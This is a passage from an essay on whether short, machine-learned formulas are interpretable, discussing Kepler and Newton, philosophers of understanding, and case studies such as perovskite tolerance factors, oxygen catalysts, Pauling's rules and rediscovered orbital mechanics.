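J is the material's volume divided by its volume at rest, and I₁ and I₂ measure how far it is stretched. The formula came from a neural network that researchers had trained to use few parameters. They called it interpretable because it fits on one line, though hardly anyone could predict its behaviour by looking at it. Rowan and Doostan consider it interpretable because everyone in the field knows what it represents. It gives the energy that a deformation stores, which is part of the theory of elastic materials. They would also consider an ordinary neural network interpretable if it gave this energy.

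A scientist who knows what the formula means can check it even without being able to read it. A material at rest should store no energy. At rest, J is 1 and I₁ and I₂ are both 3, and the formula gives −0.005, which is zero to within the rounding of its constants. The material also should not swell or shrink on its own, so at rest the rate at which its energy changes as it expands in all directions should be zero. The formula gives a rate of about −0.001 per unit of J, which is also practically zero.

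These checks would work equally well on a black box, so a model can qualify as interpretable even when nobody can see how it calculates its results. This is a weakness of the definition for a scientist who wants to find errors. The definition also depends on the field. An engineer treats the stored energy as something to measure, while a statistical physicist might want to derive it from the molecules and would regard the same formula as unexplained. Rowan and Doostan accept this, and hold that each field decides which principles to treat as basic.

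### Kepler before Newton

The engineers Rowan and Doostan think a formula can be short and predict well without being interpretable. Their example is Kepler, whom papers on symbolic regression often cite as their model. His first two laws, published in 1609, state that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third, from 1619, relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit. In their view, nobody could interpret these laws until Newton derived them, because Kepler did not know why they held and lacked the modern concept of gravitational force.

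Kepler did have a physical explanation, though. He presented his 1609 book as a physics of the heavens based on causes, and believed that fibres reaching out from the Sun swept the planets along as it turned. That explanation was wrong, but his laws were accurate, which shows that a formula's success is little evidence for its discoverer's explanation of it.

Newton's connection between Kepler's third law and gravity is easiest to follow for a circular orbit. A planet at distance r from the Sun with period T moves at a speed of 2πr/T. To stay on the circle, it must accelerate towards the Sun at the speed squared divided by r, which is 4π²r/T². Kepler's law is T² = kr³, where k is the same for every planet. Substituting this gives an acceleration of 4π²/(kr²), so the Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance.

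In 1684, Edmond Halley presented to the Royal Society a paper in which Newton went the other way and derived Kepler's laws from an inverse-square force. In the theory of gravity that followed, the acceleration is GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass, so Kepler's constant k must equal 4π²/GM. The constant now depended on the mass at the centre and was no longer just a number that fitted the planets. For example, the distance of the moon Io from Jupiter is about 1/355 of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and its orbit takes about 1/206 of a year. Jupiter's mass is therefore 206²/355³, or about a thousandth, of the Sun's, which nobody could have calculated from Kepler's third law alone.

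Gravity both pulls objects to the ground and keeps the Moon in orbit. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an object on the ground, so under an inverse-square law its acceleration should be 1/3,600 of 9.8 metres per second squared, or 0.0027. This matches the acceleration calculated from its orbit. Rowan and Doostan see this kind of unification as the purpose of interpretation. They follow the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who held that good explanations describe as much of nature as possible with a few laws.

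Kepler's case also shows why a law can be hard to find without the right concepts. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) notes that most programs look for either concepts or equations and need prior knowledge of the other. It describes a system that looks for both together, assuming only that the concepts change over time according to differential equations.

### Whether a new law can be interpretable

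If a model is interpretable only when scientists can derive it from basic principles, a new basic principle can't be interpretable. Rowan and Doostan accept this consequence and think researchers have paid it too little attention. They point out that the physicist Christiaan Huygens found Newton's idea of gravitational attraction "absurd", and that Leibniz tried to explain it by a fluid-like substance filling space. Later scientists became familiar with force, and familiarity took the place of an explanation. Under this definition, searches for interpretable equations are limited to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, meaning work on well-defined problems within an accepted theory.

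No historical case could refute this limit, because it follows from the definition. It matters mainly to scientists looking for new principles, which most never do. Many discoveries can be explained by known principles. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 after others had used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict where it was. The planet was new, but the explanation used only Newton's laws. Similarly, a chemist can find an unknown side reaction that known principles explain.

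Gambhir and colleagues set a weaker limit. They hold that a result must be explainable before anyone can call it a discovery, but they require only that scientists relate it to what they know, and finding a conflict can be enough. In their imaginary case of the extra α/r³ term, for example, Newton could have seen that his theory had no place for it. Deciding whether to doubt the formula or the theory would then take the same reasoning as any other unexpected result, even if a computer had found the formula.

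They also treat explainability as a matter of degree. For example, physicists simulate how stars form in galaxies with rules that are only partly grounded in physics. A new formula can therefore start with little meaning and gain more. This describes Kepler's third law better than a definition under which the law suddenly gained meaning in 1684.

Rowan and Doostan still see a use for short formulas whose meaning nobody knows. Suppose scientists who had never heard of diffusion had two models of the substance in the channel, a neural network and an equation with only the λ₁ and λ₂ terms. Neither would be interpretable. But scientists could later derive the equation from a theory, just as it follows from the conservation of mass, whereas they are very unlikely to derive the many nested functions of a neural network. The ideal gas law is another formula that was explained later. Chemists used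 it for decades before anyone explained it by the motion of molecules.

These cases are all successes, but a short formula may never get an explanation. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun in astronomical units, 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. It gives 19.6 for Uranus, which astronomers later discovered at 19.2, and 2.8 for the gap where they found the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.77. But it gives 38.8 for Neptune, which is at 30.1, and nobody has found an accepted derivation. Before astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846, the rule would have looked much like Kepler's laws, because it was simple and had made successful predictions.

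Rowan and Doostan add that their defence of short formulas applies only to formulas that somebody might derive. They doubt that sparsity has much value for purely empirical relations, such as the stored energy of rubber. Many of the formulas that chemists fit are empirical, and the better reasons to keep those short are that short formulas are easy to check and use.

### Understanding as the ability to use a theory

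Some philosophers think understanding doesn't depend on derivation. De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory doesn't have to be true, so idealised or even fictional models can provide understanding. But the theory must be intelligible, meaning that it has qualities that help scientists build models with it.

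A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations, according to a test quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. Simplicity helps some scientists do this, while others rely on a visual picture or a familiar cause. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) had already argued that whether a theory is intelligible can change over time, as happened with gravity after Huygens.

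This view is more favorable to short formulas. A physicist who can see from the λ₄ term where the substance will disappear fastest is using the equation as the test describes, even without knowing the mechanism. But de Regt also requires an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent, and a single fitted equation may not count as a theory.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that even these conditions may be too weak, because a just-so story invented to fit the facts could meet them. Kepler's fibres came close to meeting them, since they gave him a cause to reason with and a picture of the planets' motion, but no such fibres exist.

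If intelligibility depends on skill, the same formula can be intelligible to a physicist but not to a chemist. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* adds that finding meaning in a model's parts often takes an expert in both the model and the system it describes. A short formula helps users who are experts only in the system, because reading it takes little knowledge of machine learning. Recognising an edge detector inside an image network, for example, requires knowing how such networks work.

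### Evidence that a model matches the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it describes.

Her main example is a readable model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other type. After enough moves the board was segregated, although every coin would have accepted a mixed neighbourhood. Anyone can follow the rule, but at first the model showed only how segregation could arise, not whether real neighbourhoods become segregated this way. Tests many years later gave limited evidence that such preferences play a part.

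Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected to cancer, so the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Another predicts diseases from medical records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network may have been tracking doctors' decisions as well as disease.
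- The last sorted dating-site photographs by people's stated sexual orientation. Its developers offered it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also used grooming and the style of the photographs, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

Because all three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that differences in the evidence account for the differences in understanding. The comparison is persuasive about the last network, but less so about the first, because most of the understanding there comes from what doctors already knew. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan generally overstates how much such models explain. In Jensen's view, the models are grounded in data, but scientists don't know the causes behind the patterns. Kepler's laws fit this description well, since they matched the observations closely and lacked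 only a mechanism.

On either account, scientists need evidence from outside the formula. If λ₁ in the transport equation is the speed of the current, it should match the speed of a drifting float and double when the flow doubles. A physicist could check this in an afternoon without knowing how the search worked. The isoxazole's reaction with palladium was the same kind of evidence, because the chemists obtained it without the model.

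### Believing one understands

Scientists may not look for this evidence if they feel they already understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) discusses the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something. In one experiment it cites, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Scientists can make a related mistake by treating a model's accurate predictions as an explanation, even though the model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data.

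Messeri and Crockett, an anthropologist and a psychologist, write about AI tools in general and regard the opacity of many predictive models as an obstacle to developing theories. But some of their evidence suggests that readable models carry a risk too. Experiments show that people prefer simple, quantitative explanations and sometimes feel they understand something when they don't. A short formula is both simple and quantitative, so it could create a stronger illusion of understanding than a neural network, which scientists at least know they don't understand. None of the experiments Messeri and Crockett describe compared formulas with neural networks.

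They also expect the risk to grow when scientists use AI outside their own field, because they may not notice when a result is too good to be true. A physicist running a symbolic regression is only partly outside their field. They are well placed to judge whether a term makes physical sense, but less able to judge whether the search tried so many formulas that one was bound to fit. That same knowledge of physics also helps them invent a meaning for a spurious term.

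Trying to derive the term is a good safeguard. An engineer who sees the squared term in the beam formula may accept stiffening as the explanation. If they write out the mechanics, they will get a cubed term instead and know that the formula needs another look.

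## What readable models have added in chemistry and materials science

A readable model can give chemists a predictor that quickly makes estimates for compounds nobody has made, a hypothesis about a property they had overlooked, or an explanation of a mechanism. Explaining a mechanism takes more work, because chemists have to know why the model's rule holds and check that reason independently. Most of the successes in chemistry and materials science so far are predictors.

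### A tolerance factor for perovskites

Perovskites are crystals with the formula ABX₃, where A and B are positive ions and X is usually oxygen or a halogen. Six X ions surround each B ion in an octahedron, neighbouring octahedra share corners, and the larger A ions sit in the gaps. Chemists want perovskites for solar cells, batteries and catalysts, but many combinations of A, B and X form other crystal structures.

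For more than 90 years, chemists have guessed which combinations will work from Goldschmidt's tolerance factor:

t = (r_A + r_X) / (√2 (r_B + r_X))

The r's are the radii of the ions, and t equals 1 when hard spheres of those sizes fit together perfectly. The factor works poorly for the heavier halogens. Travis, Glover and colleagues (2016) showed in *On the application of the tolerance factor* that it fails for the 32 known inorganic iodide perovskites. They attributed this to the radii, because bonds to heavy halogens are more covalent than bonds to oxygen, and proposed new radii.

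Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *New tolerance factor to predict the stability of perovskite oxides and halides*, kept the standard radii and looked for a better formula. They had 576 ABX₃ compounds that experimenters had already classified, and SISSO built about three billion candidates from the ions' charges and radii. The best was

τ = r_X/r_B − n_A × (n_A − (r_A/r_B) / ln(r_A/r_B))

Here n_A is the charge of the A ion, and a τ below 4.18 predicts a perovskite. In lanthanum cobalt oxide, LaCoO₃, the ionic radii are 1.36 ångströms for lanthanum, 0.545 for cobalt and 1.35 for oxygen. This makes r_X/r_B 2.48 and r_A/r_B 2.50, and dividing 2.50 by its natural logarithm gives 2.73. Lanthanum has a charge of 3, so τ is 2.48 − 3 × (3 − 2.73), or about 1.7. Bartel and colleagues converted τ values into probabilities and gave LaCoO₃, a known perovskite, a 98.9 percent chance of being one.

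The table shows how often each factor classified the 576 compounds correctly. Bartel and colleagues chose the accepted range for the older factor, t, to suit these same compounds (0.825 to 1.059), so the comparison is fair to it.

| Compounds | Goldschmidt's t (%) | τ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74 | 92 |
| Oxides | 83 | 92 |
| Fluorides | 83 | 92 |
| Chlorides | 51 | 90 |
| Bromides | 56 | 93 |
| Iodides | 33 | 91 |

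Most of the gain comes from rejecting compounds that don't form perovskites. About half of these compounds pass Goldschmidt's test, but only 11 percent pass the τ test. NaBeCl₃, for example, has an ideal Goldschmidt factor (t = 1.0), but beryllium is too small to hold six chloride ions apart. The compound's τ is about 5.8, well above the limit for perovskites.

Bartel and colleagues also found evidence that inaccurate ionic radii don't explain the errors of Goldschmidt's formula. When they put a revised set of radii for heavy halides into τ, its accuracy on the 129 compounds the set covers fell from 91 to 86 percent. They concluded that the errors came from the form of Goldschmidt's formula.

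Picking the best of three billion formulas is a way of fitting, so τ could overfit, although they argue that it cannot because they fitted only one number, the limit of 4.18. Better evidence against overfitting is that τ correctly classified 94 percent of the 116 compounds they kept out of the search.

τ was also tested on 918 known compounds with the composition of double perovskites, which have two different B ions. It classified 91 percent correctly, but 868 of the 918 are perovskites, so calling every one a perovskite would have been right 95 percent of the time. By the published figures, τ correctly identified only about 30 of the 50 that are not perovskites. Bartel and colleagues then listed 23,314 undiscovered double perovskites that τ predicts to be stable, and a chemist working through the list may find more failures than the 91 percent accuracy suggests.

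### What the tolerance factor explains

Chemists already knew that the octahedral factor μ, which is r_B/r_X, must exceed 0.414, because below that the X ions around B touch each other before they touch B. A reader can nearly recover this limit from τ when the A ion has a charge of 1. The term in τ that divides r_A/r_B by its own logarithm is at least 2.718 whenever r_A/r_B is greater than 1, so τ can fall below 4.18 only if r_X/r_B is below 2.46, which means that μ is above 0.406. Nobody gave the search this limit, so the agreement is some reason to trust τ.

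For A ions with a charge of 3, the same calculation allows μ as low as 0.20, which the geometry does not explain. Bartel and colleagues acknowledge that the role of the charge is harder to interpret. The charge is 1 in 245 of their 576 compounds, and it adds nothing in those cases.

Nor is the exact form certain. When they removed the ratios of radii from the starting list, the best formula was

r_B / (n_X (r_A − r_B)) + r_B/r_A − r_X/r_B

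with n_X the charge of the X ion. It was right for 89 percent of the compounds, and a third formula that used electronegativities reached 90 percent. The gap between 92 and 89 percent is only about 17 compounds. The two formulas without electronegativity both contain r_X/r_B, and both run off to infinity as A and B approach the same size. Chemists have an explanation for this too: when the two ions are alike, they prefer structures that give them similar surroundings. These common features are more likely to reflect nature than the logarithm is.

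Ghiringhelli, one of the scientists who found τ, has argued that researchers should accept a learned formula as a law, not just a stopgap, when it is consistent with what their field already knows. By that standard, τ is an excellent predictor, but its mechanism is partly explained, and the explanation covers the older part of the formula.

Quantum-mechanical calculations need a specific crystal structure to start from. For CaZrO₃ and CaHfO₃, the calculations used a perfectly cubic structure and so wrongly suggested that the compounds were unstable. Both are real perovskites with a distorted structure, and the tolerance factor τ gave each about a 65 percent chance of being a perovskite. *Achievements, challenges, and future prospects for industrialization of perovskite solar cells*, a review for people who make solar cells, gives τ as the corrected tolerance factor. *ML-guided screening of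 chalcogenide perovskites as solar energy materials* (2026) reports a different factor for compounds of sulphur and selenium, with a limit of 0.846, which researchers found by running SISSO on known halides and chalcogenides.

### A descriptor for oxygen catalysts

Splitting water to make hydrogen also produces oxygen, and this slow half of the process needs a good catalyst. In *Simple descriptor derived from symbolic regression*, Weng, Song and colleagues (2020) looked for a formula to guide the choice of catalyst. Because published measurements came from different laboratories under different conditions, they made 18 known oxide perovskites themselves. They prepared four samples of each, measured every sample three times, and recorded the voltage needed to drive each of five currents. This gave 1,080 values, with lower voltages indicating better catalysts.

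They then ran gplearn, a free genetic-programming library, with 432 combinations of settings. Nine formulas made up the Pareto front. The shortest, 1.751/t, had a typical error of 0.029 volts, and the longest, with a complexity of 12, had an error of 0.022. They chose one in between, with an error of 0.025:

V = 1.554 μ/t + 1.092

Chemists can also use the formula to choose ions for new catalysts. Large A ions raise t and small B ions lower μ, so both should lower the voltage. Catalyst chemists had mostly used calcium, strontium, barium or lanthanum and its neighbours for A, so Weng and colleagues considered the larger caesium ion. They ranked 3,545 possible oxides by μ/t and tried to make 13 with low values.

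Five of the 13 were pure perovskites, and the other eight contained impurities. Four of the five beat BSCF, a standard benchmark made of barium, strontium, cobalt and iron. The formula had predicted that the fifth would do worse than BSCF because its μ/t is higher. It predicted the best performance for Sr₀.₂₅Ba₀.₇₅NiO₃, whose μ/t of 0.315 is below the range of the original 18 compounds (0.344 to 0.433). That compound held its voltage for 12 hours of testing, while BSCF was down to 90 percent after nine.

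Weng and colleagues' work is the strongest case in this section, because they went from data to a formula to new substances that worked. It is also fairly close to what a non-specialist user could do, because the team of physicists, chemists and materials scientists ran a general-purpose program. That program recovered only 5 percent of the secret formulas in Kahlmeyer's test, but the team made up for its weakness with careful data and a good choice of inputs. When they gave it the radii in place of t and μ, its formulas were mostly less accurate.

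The case also shows that one readable rule can exclude a material discovered with another. Goldschmidt's factor for Sr₀.₂₅Ba₀.₇₅NiO₃ is 1.127, above the accepted range, and τ, calculated with Weng's radii, is about 4.3, just over the limit. A chemist screening candidates with either factor would have rejected this catalyst.

It is still unclear why μ/t works. Weng and colleagues suggest that less stable structures are more active, but leave the question to later research. They also mention a rival explanation based on charge. Caesium carries a smaller charge than lanthanum, so the B ions must carry a larger one, and earlier work had found that a larger charge on nickel or cobalt speeds up the reaction. A larger charge also shrinks the ion and lowers μ. The size of the B ion may therefore predict activity only because it varies with the ion's charge. The formula gave chemists a predictor and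 a hypothesis, but no mechanism. Even so, *Bifunctional Electrocatalysts with High-Entropy Alloys*, a 2026 review, presents the straight-line fit as validating μ/t for rapid screening.

### Formulas found with a language model

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-examined Weng's 18 compounds in *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression*. Wan-Jian Yin worked on both papers. In the new system, much as in the arrangement Xie and colleagues favoured, a language model sets up the search and PySR runs it. After each of up to 100 rounds, the language model reviews the results and adjusts its choice of variables and search limits. Guan and colleagues estimate that this shrinks the search about 100,000-fold.

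Their formula for the oxygen catalysts is

V = (μ + 0.127) × (3.24 + 0.0016/(t − 1.1))

The formula fits the 18 compounds better than μ/t does, but it divides by zero at t = 1.1, which lies inside the data, between BSCF at 1.082 and BaFeO₃ at 1.119. For an oxide with a t of 1.099 and a μ of 0.39, it gives 0.85 volts, which is below the thermodynamic minimum of 1.23 volts for forming oxygen. Guan and colleagues describe the term with t as too small to matter much, which is true for most of the compounds. But anyone who used the formula to screen thousands of candidates would find those with t near 1.1 at the top or bottom of the list for no physical reason.

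Guan and colleagues also found formulas that use only μ, such as V = ln μ + 2.623, and still fit better than μ/t. The table shows the results of all three formulas for BSCF and the five oxides that Weng and colleagues made, using their values of μ and t.

| Oxide | μ/t (volts) | μ alone (volts) | Formula with t − 1.1 (volts) | Beat BSCF in the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSCF (benchmark) | 1.65 | 1.68 | 1.63 | |
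| Cs₀.₂₅La₀.₇₅Mn₀.₅Ni₀.₅O₃ | 1.67 | 1.70 | 1.68 | No |
| Cs₀.₄La₀.₆Mn₀.₂₅Co₀.₇₅O₃ | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.52 | Yes |
| Cs₀.₃La₀.₇NiO₃ | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.57 | Yes |
| SrNi₀.₇₅Co₀.₂₅O₃ | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.57 | Yes |
| Sr₀.₂₅Ba₀.₇₅NiO₃ | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.59 | Yes |

The formula with μ alone does nearly as well as μ/t on the new oxides, so the size of the A ion may not matter at all. That would weaken the case for half of the original recipe, although caesium could still help through its charge. A chemist could test this by replacing strontium with barium, which has the same charge but is larger, while keeping the B ions the same. If μ/t is right, raising t from 1.05 to 1.12 at a μ of 0.39 should lower the voltage by about 0.04 volts, whereas the voltage should stay the same if only μ matters.

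The other two formulas concern stiffness and light absorption. For the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a crystal resists compression, the search returned

B = 0.51 × ((n_A + 25.7)/a − EN_B) − EA_B/IP_B − 1.75

Here a is the spacing of the crystal lattice, and EN_B, EA_B and IP_B are the B atom's electronegativity, electron affinity and ionisation energy. On ten unusual perovskites, the formula's error was half that of the better of two neural networks. Guan and colleagues interpret EA_B/IP_B as the softness of the atom's electron cloud, and the term with a as a linear version of an older empirical formula that contains n_A × n_B. The match with the older formula is only approximate. The charges n_A and n_B add up to 6 in these oxides, so as n_A goes from 1 to 3, their product goes from 5 to 8 to 9, while the new term rises in equal steps.

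One study fitted a formula for the band gap, the energy that determines which colours of light a material can absorb, to data on 745 lead-free double perovskites. An earlier SISSO formula for the same data shares one term with it, the cube of the X ion's electronegativity divided by the fourth power of the B atom's number of valence electrons, with coefficients of 0.053 and 0.056. This agreement between two different searches is decent evidence for a pattern in the data. Elsewhere, one formula uses the A atom's number of valence electrons and the other uses its square root. That number is always 1 or 11 in these data, and two values are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

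Guan and colleagues tested all three formulas on existing data and report no new synthesis or measurement. In 2020, Weng's team used μ/t to choose the oxides in the table. The 2026 formulas are predictors that were given physical interpretations after the fit, and no laboratory result yet supports those interpretations.

### Hypotheses from failed syntheses

The Haverford chemists who mined their old notebooks also wanted predictions, but readability gave them something else. They described each reaction by almost 300 properties and trained a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between successes and failures in a space with one dimension per property. People can't read such a boundary, but this model was the one that reached the 89 percent success rate, in a trial of nearly 500 reactions according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions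 from failed experiments* (2016). According to ChemistryViews, the model's success did not depend on how closely the new organic ingredients resembled the old ones.

The chemists made a decision tree from this model, and Scientific American lists what they learned from it. Polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's charge, mattered in a way they had not expected from their laboratory experience. When the organic ingredient had low polarizability, they had to pay attention to sodium. For another group, the vanadium had to start in a particular oxidation state, and for especially large ingredients, charge density was critical.

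A chemist can test these hypotheses by changing the sodium or the vanadium. But they describe a model trained on laboratory notebooks. Haverford College's *Team of Haverford Faculty and Students Publish in "Nature"* (2019) reports that the same team later found human biases in reaction data that hold back exploratory synthesis. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics* warns that such biases carry over into any model trained on the data, and that leaving out failed experiments makes models overconfident. If chemists rarely try an ingredient except under their favourite conditions, a rule in the decision tree may reflect that habit rather than the chemistry.

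A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Understanding structural adaptability* by Xu, Olshansky and colleagues, dealt with this by designing new experiments to find out which organic molecules could sit inside a particular vanadium selenite framework. The team fitted a small decision tree to 75 old reactions and used it only to identify which conditions and properties were worth varying. They then added some of their own, for a total of ten factors. Testing every combination of high and low levels would have taken 1,024 reactions, so they used a standard statistical design to select 128 that still covered the range evenly.

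Xu and colleagues ran all 128 reactions. The framework formed in 27, although the organic molecule broke down in eight of those. They made five new compounds. A tree fitted to the old and new reactions together again picked out ring-shaped molecules, certain nitrogen groups and acidity, so those factors did not come only from the chemists' habits recorded in the notebooks. They did not test the polarizability idea directly. They say that their final tree ranks influences that chemists had already proposed for these materials, so it confirms and quantifies existing ideas more than it identifies a new mechanism.

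Decision trees suited this laboratory well because a chemist can quickly turn a branch into an experiment, and 75 reactions are too few for most black-box models. But the group included computer scientists, and no comparison shows whether chemists would have picked worse factors without the tree.

### Pauling's rules on five thousand oxides

Chemists used readable rules long before computers could find them. In 1929 Linus Pauling published five rules for the structure of ionic crystals, which generations of students have learned. The rules describe the polyhedron that negative ions form around each positive ion. George, Waroquiers and colleagues (2020) were the first to test all five statistically, using about 5,000 known oxides, in *The Limited Predictive Power of the Pauling Rules*.

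| Rule | Result for the oxides |
|---|---|
| 1. The ratio of the radii sets how many neighbours a positive ion has | Right for 66% of the surroundings tested |
| 2. The bond strengths reaching each oxygen add up to its charge of 2 | Nearly exact for about 20% of oxygen atoms |
| 3. Shared edges, and especially shared faces, make a crystal less stable | 63% of connected pairs share a corner, 27% an edge, 10% a face |
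| 4. Highly charged ions with few neighbours keep their polyhedra apart | 40% of structures are exceptions |
| 5. Each kind of ion keeps to one type of surroundings | True of about 70% of structures |

Under the second rule, the strengths of the bonds around each oxygen should add up to 2, the size of its charge. A bond's strength is the positive ion's charge divided by its number of neighbours. In quartz, silicon has a charge of 4 and four neighbours, so each bond has a strength of 1, and an oxygen between two silicons gets exactly 2. In indium phosphate, phosphorus bonds have a strength of 5/4 and indium bonds 3/6. Some oxygens touch one phosphorus and two indiums, for a total of 2.25, and others touch one of each, for 1.75. George and colleagues allowed a deviation of only 0.01, so indium phosphate fails. The rule held almost perfectly in 221 oxides with very symmetrical surroundings.

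Only 13 percent of the oxides satisfied Pauling's rules 2 to 5 together. This is a strict test, since four unrelated rules that each held for 70 percent of structures would all hold for only 24 percent. Pauling also worded several of the rules as tendencies, and the third does well as one. Among ions with eight neighbours or fewer, under 2 percent of connected pairs share a face.

The fourth rule is more troubling because it came with a reason. Highly charged ions repel each other, so their polyhedra should stay apart. George and colleagues found that the number of neighbours did affect whether polyhedra connect, but the charge did not. Perovskites are among the exceptions. In barium titanate (BaTiO₃), the titanium ions have a charge of +4 and their octahedra join directly, which suggests that covalent bonding can matter more than repulsion. So a readable rule with a sensible mechanism can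 still be wrong about a whole family of crystals. Chemists knew of exceptions for decades, but they could learn the failure rate only by counting cases, not by reading the rules.

*Understanding and rationalizing the structure of ionic solids* applied a newer rule by Beck for the number of neighbours to 1,038 compounds and reports a success rate of 82.2 percent, higher than for any single Pauling rule. That figure combines the 59.9 percent of cases where the rule matched the real structure outright with another 22.3 percent where it did not, but its supporters could explain the deviation afterwards. They say they have shown only that the rule describes known crystals, and they leave prediction to later work.

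George and colleagues recommend dropping the formula for the first rule. Many ions occur in several kinds of surroundings, so no single ratio can predict which one an ion will have in a new oxide. The researchers suggest that chemists instead check a proposed structure against a table of how often each ion has appeared in each kind of surroundings.

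## What readable models have added in physics

Physicists can test a search for formulas by giving it data whose law they already know, and many of the best-known successes in physics are rediscoveries of known laws. A few searches have found new formulas. As in chemistry, most of these predict well, but nobody has fully explained them.

### Gravity from the orbits of planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a neural network on the motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data gave their positions every half hour from 1980 to 2013, and the network learned from the first 30 years. It added up the effects of pairs of bodies, as Cranmer and colleagues' network did for simulated particles, then divided the total force on each body by an adjustable number to get the acceleration. The team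 did not supply the masses, so training had to find them by adjusting these numbers.

The trained network predicted orbits well for several months before drifting off course. The team then ran PySR on 500 examples of the forces inside the network. Newton's law of gravity scored best among more than a hundred million candidate formulas, and it predicted the orbits better than the network did. When the team replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from about 9.1 percent to 1.6 percent.

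The remaining errors make physical sense. A planet's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so the mass can be estimated only from the planet's pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, which makes their masses hard to estimate.

Lemos and colleagues built much of Newton's mechanics into the network before training. The network divided force by mass to get acceleration, which is Newton's second law, and the team imposed his third law by making the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. The network also added forces together, and the team rotated the data at random so that no direction would be special. The search only had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance. Lemos and colleagues state these assumptions and argue that no search can find a theory without some assumptions.

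The data also made the task easier. They came from Horizons, a NASA service that calculates positions from a model of the solar system fitted to observations. That model already includes gravity, so the data were much smoother than Kepler's.

### Physics hidden in a scoring rule

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* that their program had found laws of motion from recordings of moving objects, such as a double pendulum, "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dispute this. The program scored a candidate formula f by comparing the measured rate at which one variable, x, changed relative to another, y, with a rate calculated from f:

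(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx)

Here dx/dy is the measured rate, and ∂f/∂x is how fast f changes when only x changes. Multiplying the denominator by dx/dy gives the numerator, so the fraction equals dx/dy whatever f is. The published rule therefore gives every formula a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this using Schmidt and Lipson's own data on an oscillator.

Since the program did find sensible formulas, Hillar and Sommer inferred that it used a slightly different rule, which can carry a plus or a minus sign. For a weight on a spring with position x, velocity v and acceleration a, the plus sign favours formulas for which

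a · ∂f/∂v + v · ∂f/∂x = 0

The energy, ½v² + ½ω²x², meets this condition. The spring's acceleration is −ω²x, where ω depends on its stiffness and the weight, so the two terms cancel. The minus sign makes the rule favour the Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For the Lagrangian, the condition is just Newton's second law, so the rule already contained the physics that the program seemed to discover.

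This objection is weaker for the plus sign. For a single spring, the condition only requires f to stay constant over time, as any search for a conserved quantity would. In systems with more moving parts, the condition requires the terms for one part to cancel by themselves. That goes further, because it follows from Hamilton's equations, a reformulation of Newton's mechanics. *Science* rejected the comment, and the original claim still appears in print, for example in the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023).

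A newer rediscovery raises the same question. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, recovered laws of gravity from data on the solar system, planets around other stars, and binary stars. Their program had to predict the force on each body, which they had calculated from its orbit using Newton's second law. One of the program's results, F = m(4π²/T²)R, is the second law for a circular orbit, so the program had returned the rule used to calculate the forces. But it also found Kepler's third law, that T²/R³ is constant, from the observations. For binary stars, it found the more general version, which uses the sum of the two masses.

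### Forces in a dusty plasma

A wrong assumption built into a model can prevent it from describing a system. A dusty plasma, for example, is an ionised gas with charged dust grains floating in it. Ions stream past the grains and gather behind them, so the wake behind one grain can exert a force on another without an equal force in return. A network that makes every force equal and opposite, as the solar system network did, could not describe these interactions.

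Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) designed a machine learning model around the physics of dusty plasmas and applied it to their own experiments. The forces they inferred differed from what physicists expected from textbook theory. Their paper, *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026), a study of unequal forces between charged particles, cites it.

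This result is stronger evidence than a rediscovery, because the data came from a laboratory and the team had no known law to aim for. The model didn't need to be fully readable. If one part of a model represents the force between two grains, a physicist can plot that part against distance and compare it with theory, even if a network computes it.

It is also one of the few cases where an experimenter built the model. Yu ran the experiments with Justin Burton and wrote all the code. But all four authors worked on the machine learning theory, so they were specialist users.

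### A formula for dark matter

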